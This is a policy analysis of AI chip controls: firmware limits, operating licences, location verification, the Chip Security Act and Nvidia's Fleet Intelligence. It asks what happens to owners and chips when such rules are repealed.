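With the broadcast flag, a government ordered a control and then lost the power to require it. The flag is a digital code in a television broadcast that instructs receiving equipment not to redistribute the programme. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, ordered makers of digital television equipment to build in recognition of the flag from 1 July 2005. Nine library and consumer organisations sued. On 6 May 2005 the D.C. Circuit held in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC had no authority over what a receiver does after a broadcast has ended.

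The ruling came eight weeks before the mandate would have taken effect, so no manufacturer had yet been required to comply. The void rules stayed in print for six more years, until the FCC deleted them in September 2011 in its *Broadcast Applications and Proceedings; Fairness Doctrine and Digital Broadcast Television Redistribution Control* (2011), describing them as obsolete and without legal effect. It also removed some unrelated rules by mistake and issued *Digital Broadcast Television Redistribution Control; Corrections* (2011) a month later to correct the error.

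Meanwhile, the flag appeared to have turned up in a product. On 12 May 2008, people using Windows Vista's Media Center to record two NBC programmes, *American Gladiators* and *Medium*, got a message that the copyright holder had blocked recording. Microsoft first said it had built the technology into Windows based on FCC rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had helped bring the lawsuit, replied that the courts had thrown those rules out and that even the FCC's version would have allowed home recording.

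Microsoft soon changed its account, which seriously weakens the claim that Media Center was obeying the defunct mandate. Forno (2008), in *Broadcast Flag by any other name*, reproduced a CNET report of 28 May in which Microsoft denied supporting the broadcast flag. The company said that nothing in Media Center would have stopped the recordings, though the software did obey CGMS-A, a copy-control signal designed for analogue television. NBC said it had accidentally set CGMS-A on the two programmes. CNET pointed out that an analogue signal shouldn't have been able to stop a digital recording, but its report didn't explain the discrepancy.

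By Microsoft's corrected account, the company was still enforcing a control that the law did not require. A year earlier, *Windows Media Center DRM* (2007), a post on a Harvard-hosted blog, had noted that manufacturers were free to ignore CGMS-A and that Microsoft had chosen to obey it for the sake of content providers. Television companies wanted the restriction, and Microsoft presumably wanted their programmes on its software. Viewers learned of the restriction only when a recording failed, and Microsoft's spokeswoman attributed it to FCC rules that were void but still in print. A buyer of AI chips would have even more trouble finding out whether a limit came from a current law, a repealed one or a private agreement.

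### When the maker cannot or will not sign

Petrie suggests that governments could get a firmware limit installed by ordering chip owners to update, making the update a condition of easier export approval, or tying it to the warranty. A simple repeal includes no such order or incentive to remove the limit, so removal depends on the maker.

The maker may have closed by the time the rules are repealed. Its signing key may then be lost or belong to whoever bought its assets, and the chips will still reject firmware without a valid signature. Nvidia is unlikely to disappear soon, but a mandate would also apply to smaller companies. A failing company could publish its key so that owners could remove the limit from their own chips, but Petrie's warning about stolen keys would then apply, because anyone could pass off altered firmware as genuine. Publishing a final signed version without the limit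 would be much safer, if the company still had engineers to write and test it.

A company that survives may stop supporting old models, because writing firmware for them costs money and brings in no new sales. Nvidia removed the mining limit from its previous generation of cards with a driver it was already releasing for the launch of a newer card. Had it dropped the older cards from its drivers a month earlier, they would have kept the limit. AI chips can also stay in use long after their maker has shifted its focus to newer models. Large clusters were still running on Hopper chips at the end of 2025.

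The maker may also gain from keeping the limit. On the day Nvidia announced its mining limit, it launched a line of mining processors without display outputs. Nvidia presented the limit as a way to get cards to gamers, but slower gaming cards also gave miners a reason to buy the new line. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate* described the mining processors and the weakened gaming cards as carrot and stick.

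The sums would be larger for AI chips. If a customer owns *N* chips that firmware holds to a fraction *f* of full speed, lifting the limit adds as much computing power as buying N × (1 − f) new full-speed chips of the same model. With 10,000 chips held to half speed, that is 5,000 chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, releasing the signed update could cost the maker up to $150 million in sales to that customer. The loss would be smaller if the customer couldn't afford new chips or, like many Chinese companies, couldn't get them. The maker could also charge for the update, and owners would then pay a private company to remove a limit that the government no longer required.

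Competition, however, gives the maker a reason to remove the limit. If a rival sold similar chips without one, refusing to unlock older chips would drive customers to the rival, and the maker could lose repeat orders from large buyers. But this pressure depends on the maker still hoping to sell to them. Nvidia has stopped shipping its Hopper chips to China, so a Chinese owner of an older chip with a firmware limit would have little leverage.

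## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

An operating licence is the only chip control that can become stricter when the authority behind it disappears. The licence runs out unless somebody renews it, so the owner can end up with less computing power than the rule allowed. A firmware speed limit stays the same when nobody is left to administer the rule.

Supporters want these licences because a regulator who learns that chips were stolen, or that a new training method is dangerous, can stop issuing licences and wait for the current ones to run out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes them among the tools for a "pause button", a temporary worldwide halt to training above a set size. The closest product on sale is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a related technology that already works. Its customers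 buy licences that unlock extra functions on a processor.

### A licence delivered by firmware

In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, each licence is a small file with three entries: the device number of the single chip it covers, a licence number, and a work allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is in the chip's firmware, where the chipmaker's signature protects it from editing.

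The chip goes through these steps whenever it starts up or uses up its allowance:

1. It looks in its memory for a stored licence.
2. It checks that the device number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, that the allowance is a reasonable amount, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. If no licence passes, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
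4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. For a chip running at 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion cycles per second, that gives:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days

At 2 GHz the licence would last 5.8 days. Suppose a government abolishes its licensing office without making other arrangements. If renewal dates are spread evenly and nobody has spare licences, about 13% of the chips will halt within a day, half will have halted before the end of the fourth day, and the last will halt on the eighth.

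The regulator sets this grace period, perhaps without realising it, when it chooses the size of the allowance. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right size open, since smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. A regulator who wants to be able to stop any chip within a week of an emergency also gives law-abiding owners only a week if the licensing office shuts.

Some owners would have less time than that. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so it needs a new licence after every restart. It may also run out of places to record the licences it has used. Petrie's more secure method records them in spare fuses, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. At one fuse per licence, five years of continuous running would take 237 fuses, not counting restarts. A chip with 100 spare fuses would use them up in just over two years and could then accept no more licences,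 even if the regulator were willing to issue them. Petrie proposes larger licences, which would use fewer fuses but would also mean the regulator took longer to stop a chip.

### A thousand locks on one chip

An attacker who defeats the firmware check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the circuits and repeating it in thousands of separate security blocks. Each block controls a small but necessary piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that sends data left or right. A fault in any one piece spoils the computation, so an attacker would have to get around most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

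Each block works on its own:

1. Its allowance is zero every time the power comes on.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it out of the chip as a challenge. The chip's owner would probably pass it on to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs that number with a private key and returns the signature, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
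5. The allowance drops by one with each operation, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

Each licence answers a new challenge, so an owner can't reuse an old licence and a regulator can't sign next year's licences before it closes. Wiring the public key into the chip makes it harder to load the wrong key, by accident or on purpose, and leaves no secret there to steal. It also prevents firmware updates from replacing the key or removing the check.

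Petrie argues that chips should stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. After a repeal, the difficulty is getting an "on" signal to every lawful chip, over and over, though the owners will at least be trying to receive it.

Some versions slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. That might be enough for an owner to copy data off the machine and test it. But 10,000 chips would do the work of 100, and a training run planned for a month would take more than eight years.

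Gomes points out that chips already in circulation could remain outside a licensing scheme for a long time. After a careless repeal, the newer chips, whose owners had complied with the rule, would stop working while these older ones kept running.

### Keeping the chips running after repeal

Petrie's papers describe how to run a licensing scheme but not how to close one, so the options given here for closing one are inferences from the two designs.

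A government could keep signing, with a machine approving every request and nobody reviewing any of them. In estimating how many licences authorisers would issue, Petrie assumes a million chips, 1,000 blocks on each and two licences per block per day:

10⁶ × 10³ × 2 = 2 × 10⁹ licences per day

That is 2 billion a day, or about 23,000 every second. The firmware design would need one licence per chip every 7.7 days, or about 130,000 a day for the same million chips.

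Over five years, the hardware total is 2 × 10⁹ × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹². Petrie's footnote uses the same factors but gives 36 × 10¹², about ten times too high. The larger figure would be right for chips with 10,000 blocks, a number the paper uses elsewhere, but the daily load would then be 20 billion. The error doesn't weaken the security argument, because Petrie uses the total to estimate the chance that a new challenge matches an old one, and the corrected total lowers that chance from about 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻²⁶.

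Two billion signatures a day is about 23,000 a second, and a single core of an ordinary server processor can produce tens of thousands of signatures of this kind per second. With 16 bytes for a challenge and 64 bytes for a typical signature, a million chips would exchange about 160 gigabytes a day with the signing service, which is very little for a data centre.

Reliability is harder, because a chip needs a licence for each of its blocks. If the service handled 99.9% of requests correctly, a chip with 1,000 blocks would have only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting a complete set at the first attempt. It could try again, but a long outage would halt every chip whose allowance ran out. Petrie suggests guarding against network failures with licences that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand.

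Someone would also have to run the service, and pay for its staff and secure equipment, for as long as anyone used the chips, even years after the rule had gone. The chipmaker is an obvious candidate. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that makers could distribute licences from their own servers, but leaves the decision to a regulator because makers may have a conflict of interest. A maker that took over the signing after repeal could stop its customers' chips whenever it liked.

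Whoever held the key that signs licences would have the power to stop the chips. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) locates governing authority in that key. Repeal takes away an official's legal right to refuse a licence, but an official who still holds the key can stop the chips by not signing new licences.

Automatic signing also works badly if a government lifts the rule for some owners and keeps it for others. In the 2024 design, each licence names a device, so the office can approve some chips and refuse the rest. In the main 2025 design, the chip sends out a random number that doesn't identify it, so an owner freed from the rule could submit numbers from someone else's restricted chips and get them signed.

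Instead of running a service, the government could publish the private key so that owners could sign their own licences. An owner with 10,000 chips of 1,000 blocks each would need about 230 signatures per second. One ordinary computer could easily produce these, but it would have to be running before the chips could start. Publishing this key is much safer for owners than publishing a maker's firmware key, because a forged licence can only let a chip run.

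But publishing the key frees every chip that shares it, including smuggled chips and any that the government still means to restrict. Petrie recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. Separate keys would also let a government release one batch at a time. This would help most if makers assigned batches by the rule that applied to the buyer, though resale would gradually move chips to buyers covered by other rules.

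One key may not be enough to release a chip, either. Petrie proposes mixing several types of block on each chip, in case quantum computers or some unknown attack defeat one type. Some blocks would hold a secret 256-bit key that the authoriser also has. Others would hold 10,000 secret bits, and a licence would have to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. Since these secrets should differ from block to block, releasing the chips would mean publishing a database of them. For a billion blocks, the database would take up 32 gigabytes with 256-bit keys, or 1.25 terabytes with 10,000-bit secrets. Files of that size are easy to publish, but an agency could lose or corrupt part of them without noticing.

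The cleanest solution is a permanent release, which designers would have to build in before manufacture. A signed message might blow a fuse in each block, after which the block would no longer be limited by its allowance. Every block would need its own release, because a single master switch would bring back the weak point that having thousands of blocks is meant to remove. A security engineer could still reasonably object that a thief with the release key could free chips permanently.

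Designers could also make the control expire by itself. One of Petrie's block types records each licence by writing one bit of permanent memory. Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits would cover daily licences for five years, though at one a day they would last about five and a half. Designers have to choose what the block does once the bits are used up. If it refuses further licences, the chip stops working even if the rules have been repealed. If it lets the chip run without a licence, the control ends without any office having to act.

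The firmware design offers easier exits, since the maker's signed update can remove the check altogether:

| Way out after repeal | 2024 firmware design | 2025 hardware design |
|---|---|---|
| Keep signing for a million chips | About 130,000 licences a day | About 2 billion licences a day |
| Sign a stock of licences before closing | Possible | Impossible, because each licence answers a new challenge |
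| Publish the private key | Frees the chips unless new firmware changes the public key | Frees the blocks that use that key, permanently |
| Issue new firmware | Removes the check | Can't remove the check |
| Permanent release | Unnecessary if the maker cooperates | Works only if designers included it before manufacture |

### Lost keys and saved licences

Petrie's 2025 paper treats deletion of the signing keys as an attack, since destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. It recommends encrypted backups in several places, tamper-resistant key storage devices, and strict control over access.

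Repeal could do the same damage without an attacker. Agencies that handle secrets often destroy keys they no longer need, and staff closing a licensing office might do so without knowing that the chips still depended on the key. The chipmaker could repair the firmware design with an update that replaces the public key or removes the licence check. Nobody could repair the hardware design unless its designers had wired in a second public key and the holder of the matching private key was still around. If a scheme needs signatures from several governments, there are more ways to lose a required signature.

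Breaking into the chips would be a poor last resort. Petrie designed the blocks to resist a secret project with a billion dollars to spend and 10,000 or more chips to unlock. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 10,000 new chips would cost $300 million, so replacing the old ones could well be cheaper than unlocking them. For the blocks with 10,000 secret bits, Petrie calculates that an attacker who had seen five years of licences would still need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge another. At one guess per second, that would take about a year, and the forged licence would last a month.

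Saved licences give owners of the firmware version some protection, since 47 of the example licences would keep a chip running for a year after its regulator disappeared. Petrie's 2024 paper describes stockpiling as a loophole, because an owner with a reserve could keep working through an emergency halt, and suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. That requirement would remove the owners' protection, but a regulator with some notice of a repeal could drop it and let them stock up.

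An office might go further and sign some very large licences on its last day. One for 10¹⁸ cycles would last 21 years at 1.5 GHz, if the firmware accepted an allowance that large. It would still be lost at the next power cut, so a hundred licences would only be enough for a hundred restarts. Owners would also have to load them in order, since a chip that had used licence 50 would reject numbers 1 to 49.

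With the hardware design, an owner could at most request many licences in a row and build up the allowance inside each block, until the power failed.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia publicly argued against such controls in August 2025, while defending itself in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met the company over "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the company's denial in a blog post, according to *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025).

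Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also criticises Americans who wanted governments to require such switches. It mainly argues that a built-in way to disable a chip is a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile governments would try to capture. Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems among the machines that rely on its processors. It rejects the comparison with wiping a lost phone remotely, because the phone's owner chooses that feature. It calls a hardwired switch a "permanent flaw beyond user control" and likens it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

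Petrie's hardware design answers part of Nvidia's objection. The chip has no single point to attack, and a stolen signing key would let a thief start chips, which is not the sabotage Nvidia describes. The objection is stronger outside the chip, because every block depends on the signing key, and Petrie accepts that losing all copies would be fatal. Repeal is particularly awkward for the designers because the chips could fail without a hacker or a circuit flaw.

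The two sides largely agree on the facts about user control. An operating licence is meant to be outside the owner's control, because the owner may be a smuggler. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what happens to honest owners when the system ends, which neither Nvidia's post nor Petrie's papers cover.

Nvidia's historical example, the Clipper Chip, is weaker. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt messages while letting the government read them with stored keys, and security researchers found serious flaws in it. An operating licence, by contrast, lets the authoriser stop a chip but not read what is on it. Petrie concedes, however, that sending out roughly 10 kilobytes of random-looking challenges may worry data centres that keep their machines off the internet, because stolen data might be hidden in them.

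*The Chip Security Act*, a reply to Nvidia from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, agrees that chips shouldn't have kill switches. It argues that the bill would require only location checks, which can't halt a chip. It also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, which slightly overstates the text it quotes. That text says that nobody may construe the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function. This would stop the Commerce Department from demanding operating licences under this law, but Congress could still demand them under another one.

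Some researchers who favour hardware controls dislike shutting down the whole chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a shutdown too drastic, since many threats don't require it and it would disrupt other work on the same system. The paper proposes a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows down only when needed. If slowing it down takes an active instruction, the chip would probably keep running at full speed after a repeal, because nobody would be left to send one.

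The same property would help a smuggler, who could block the instruction. The chip receives no signal whether someone has blocked it or the office that sent it has been abolished, so a default that protects lawful owners after repeal would also protect thieves while the rules are in force. Petrie gives priority to stopping thieves. A permanent release is attractive because it avoids most of this trade-off, though the government might forget to send it.

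### A bill to require operating licences

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, has wanted this kind of licensing for some time. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he planned legislation to track exported chips and to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls. Reuters described the licence check as the more complex of the two to build.

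The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. Infobae, relaying an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reported that he plans to return to his other aim with a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae described the bill only briefly and did not specify who would sign the licences, how long they would last, or whether an unlicensed chip would stop or only slow down.

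After a repeal, the timing of licence checks would affect how soon chips stopped working. If chips checked their licences only when starting up or connecting, running machines would keep working after the office closed. They would stop one by one as owners restarted them for maintenance or lost power, and some owners might not discover the problem for months. With a meter like Petrie's, most owners would find out within days.

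Congress would also have to consider early how chips could be released from licensing if the law were repealed. In a 2024 paper, Petrie expected hardware-based licensing to take two to four years, against about one year for firmware. If Congress passed Foster's bill in 2027 and it required security blocks in the circuits, the first chips with them would arrive between 2029 and 2031, after the next presidential inauguration. An administration that wanted to repeal the law could then find the design already finished, whether or not it included a way to release the chips.

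## Location checks and remote reporting

A location check reports where a chip is without limiting what it can do. If the office running the checks closes, the chip normally keeps running at full speed, so a careless repeal does far less damage than it would with an operating licence. Owners may still have the reporting software on their machines and a private contract that requires them to run it, and someone may still hold records of where their chips have been.

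### How signal delay limits the distance

Satellite navigation is little help in finding an AI chip. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, GPS signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals time a signal instead:

1. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
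2. The chip signs the number with its own private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which tells it which chip answered.
4. The server converts the time into a distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds:

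Greatest possible distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t kilometres

Suppose a company holds a licence to keep its chips in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. The fastest of many replies takes 12 milliseconds, which is enough time for a signal in fibre to travel at most 1,200 kilometres each way. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip was not there or in mainland China when it answered. It could have been in Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City, which are both within range.

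A determined smuggler might use a radio or laser link through the air, where signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second. The chip could then be up to 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. A 12-millisecond reply would put it within 1,800 kilometres, which is still short of Hainan. A 14-millisecond reply would allow 2,100 kilometres, so the chip could be in Hainan.

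Anything that slows the reply makes the chip look farther away. Someone in China therefore can't pass for someone in Malaysia by adding delay, but an honest owner with a poor connection may be unable to prove where the chip is. If the fastest reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of it, including Guangzhou. A second landmark server elsewhere can narrow the area.

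Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that people can easily route location signals through proxy networks. This is a good objection to checks that only look up an internet address, but it is much weaker against a signed and timed reply, because a proxy in Malaysia would have to pass the challenge on to the chip in China and wait for the answer. A more serious weakness, which Tee and Happel warn about in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and an ordinary computer in Malaysia could then answer for the chip. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware, which recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

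Even a perfect location check covers only part of what export officials want to know. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, treats a chip's location, its user and the purpose of the computing as separate things to verify. A chip in Kuala Lumpur that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every location check, which is why the Commerce Department wrote its November 2026 remote-access rule. If a chip doesn't respond to a check, the reason is also unclear, because its owner may have smuggled it, switched it off or lost the connection.

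### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use location checks or one of several substitutes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The House then passed an annual defence bill without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but the Senate's version included the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), so negotiators had to settle the difference.

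They have apparently done so. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the Act into the final package. Eastland reported that the Act had changed very little in the process. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final defence bill and Congress had not passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law soon.

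The most recent public text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, the Act's sponsor, offered to the House defence bill on 28 June. The final wording may differ. Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The text accepts four kinds:

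- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic sworn statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body the Secretary considers reliable
- signal checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

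The bill calls the sworn statements "attestations", but people make them, and they have nothing to do with the signed replies that chips produce.

The Secretary could satisfy the June text without any signal checks, and may set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was stricter and would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism that implements location verification. Supporters still describe the bill that way. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar praises it for implementing location verification.

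What a repeal would have to undo depends on that choice:

| Method the Secretary chooses | What remains with the owner after repeal | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Nothing on the chip | Inspectors stop coming |
| Sworn statements | Nothing on the chip | Companies stop filing them |
| Signal checks in ordinary software | An installed program that contacts a server | The owner uninstalls it, unless a contract forbids that |
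| Signal checks in firmware | Code inside the chip that answers challenges | The maker signs new firmware without it |

The June text has no expiry date. The Secretary must assess possible improvements within two years and then annually for three more years, but the export requirement would continue until Congress repealed it or the Secretary waived it. To waive it, the Secretary would have to find, among other things, that it put an undue burden on American competitiveness and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. The Secretary would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The text has no provision for what should happen to mechanisms already in use.

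Still, one of the bill's clauses would make a repeal easier. Under that clause, the bill cannot be read as directing the Secretary to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. If the Secretary requires no such mechanism, no chip will have a permanent location circuit, and the worst case will be that owners have to wait for the maker to sign new firmware.

If President Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the final rule is due in December 2027, about 13 months before the next presidential inauguration. Computing power outside the five largest American owners has grown about 2.2-fold a year. If computing power abroad grows at that rate, more than half of it would have shipped under the rule by inauguration day. Some older chips would also have a mechanism, because the requirement applies when an owner transfers a chip to another company abroad.

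### Whether the checks are feasible

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies asked the House committee to reconsider the tracking requirements, calling them burdensome and seeking a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer. The association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill again in March 2026, calling the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, Infobae reported. Hoefer also said that a chip's location is hard to interpret without context, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or a Chinese one.

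Supporters answer that the chips already have most of what a location check needs. Transformer quotes Erich Grunewald of IAPS as saying that modern AI chips can already prove their identity with a signature, and reports estimates that the firmware update would cost less than a million dollars and might take as little as six months. IAPS estimated that the checks would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, a few generalist software engineers built a working prototype for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks.

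All of these figures come from people who favour location checks, but the government's costs also look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate doesn't include what companies would spend to meet conditions attached to their export licences.

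Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the alternatives in a September 2026 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They found that signal checks and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that signal checks were the more cost-effective. They recommended relying mainly on signal checks, with a small number of inspections as a backup. The inspections help with the stolen key, because an inspector can see whether the chip that answers is in the building.

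Representative Foster, a co-sponsor, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though Infobae reported that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. By the end of November 2026 it was requiring some customers to use a location tool, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such checks are infeasible. That doesn't show whether the checks would work against a skilled smuggler.

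If the low estimates are right, cost will not be much of a reason to switch the system off after repeal. A network that costs a few million dollars a year could easily keep running because nobody decided to close it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location tool began as a way to monitor chips' health. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a service for customers with many chips spread over several data centres. The customer installs a small software agent on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects data on the chips' power use, temperature, clock speed, memory, workload and errors, as well as the server's processor, disks, network and software versions. The agent sends this data to a portal that Nvidia hosts. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the portal also shows the result of an integrity check on each server's chips.

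The portal groups machines into "compute zones" that the customer assigns, but the location estimate comes from timing. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the tool would use delays in communication with Nvidia's servers to approximate a chip's location. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* added that the tool combines these delays with the chips' signed identity data and can estimate which country they are in. This is much like the landmark-server method, with Nvidia running the landmark servers.

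The service was optional at first. Nvidia described it that way in its announcement and denied that its chips contained tracking hardware. Converge Digest reported that the service is free and supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and that Nvidia had published the agent's source code so that operators could audit it.

The location checks that Nvidia made compulsory on 30 November 2026 use this tool. They apply to neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reported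 that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time of the announcement. Epoch AI estimated in January that the world's AI computing power equalled about 15 million H100s. Even if each covered chip were as powerful as three H100s, the tool would cover only about 2% of that total, which has grown since.

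### When a company also requires the check

Suppose Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department accepts Fleet Intelligence as a valid mechanism, and a later Congress repeals the Act. A neocloud in Malaysia would then have no duty under the Act to run the agent, but its obligation to Nvidia would remain.

The repeal would change the consequences of removing the location check. Under the June text, removing it would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the main American export-control statute, so the neocloud could face government penalties. After repeal, the neocloud would be breaking only its arrangement with Nvidia. Nvidia could perhaps refuse to sell it more chips or to support the ones it has, which might worry a neocloud more than a fine.

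Chipmakers without such a policy could drop their checks at once, so a repeal might end the checks for owners of other companies' chips but not for owners of Nvidia's. If Nvidia dropped its policy while the Act was still in force, its customers would still need an approved mechanism, but they might switch to inspections or sworn statements.

The government would not necessarily lose track of the chips either. The June text leaves the Commerce Department's other export powers in place, and repealing the Act presumably would too. Nvidia tied Fleet Intelligence to the department's audits before Congress passed any such law, so the arrangement evidently doesn't depend on one. As long as the United States restricts which chips can go to China, Nvidia will have some reason to know where its chips are.

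Withdrawing the export restrictions would be a bigger change, because Nvidia would then have little use for the location data. Political pressure also partly explains the policy, which Nvidia announced three days before senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China. If the pressure eased, the company might let the requirement lapse, perhaps as quietly as it dropped its mining limit. Foreign customers could also press Nvidia to drop it, since the company has worried that talk of tracking would damage their trust. But they have no formal say in the policy, and a neocloud that needs the newest chips has few other places to buy them.

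### From observing to disabling

Fleet Intelligence and the signal checks in the Chip Security Act monitor chips but cannot disable them. If the Commerce Department learned that a chip was in Shenzhen, it would have to send investigators, block further sales to the buyer or go to court. For the same reason, a chip keeps working if the server that checks its location disappears.

That holds only while the result of the location check isn't used to control the chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down a chip found in a restricted place, once chips had the built-in mechanisms to allow it. Such a system would need a reliable way to identify and locate each chip, which a location mandate would already have supplied. If a government later required chips to pass the location check to keep their operating licences, closing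 the landmark servers would stop the chips.

The bill's clause on kill switches gives some protection against this, and in the June text the clause also names geofencing, which would restrict a chip to an approved area. But a future Secretary might argue that the clause only removes any duty to require such mechanisms and still allows the Secretary to require them. That argument would probably fail because the bill is about detecting diversion, but a plain prohibition would have prevented it.

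China's cyber regulator treated tracking and disabling as one issue in the complaint about the H20 that Schneier quoted. Transformer linked the regulator's suspicions to the American tracking bill, introduced in May 2025. The claim about tracking has since gained some support. By December Nvidia was privately demonstrating software that could estimate a chip's location, though the customer had to install it. TRT World reported that the Chinese regulator had asked whether features of this kind could serve as backdoors. No public evidence has appeared that Nvidia can shut down an H20 remotely.

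Repealing the Chip Security Act would do little to satisfy the regulator, which is asking what the chips can do, because a repeal changes only what American law requires. Publishing the agent's source code helps more, because an operator can read the code, confirm what the agent sends and remove it. But the operator can't replace the signed firmware underneath, so a buyer who suspects the firmware has to trust Nvidia whether or not Congress has passed any law.

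### Data already collected and new uses for it

The June text would let the Secretary keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers, shippers and others to supply the information. A repeal would end the power to demand updates under that law, but it would not delete the existing records, so the repealing law needs a separate provision on deletion.

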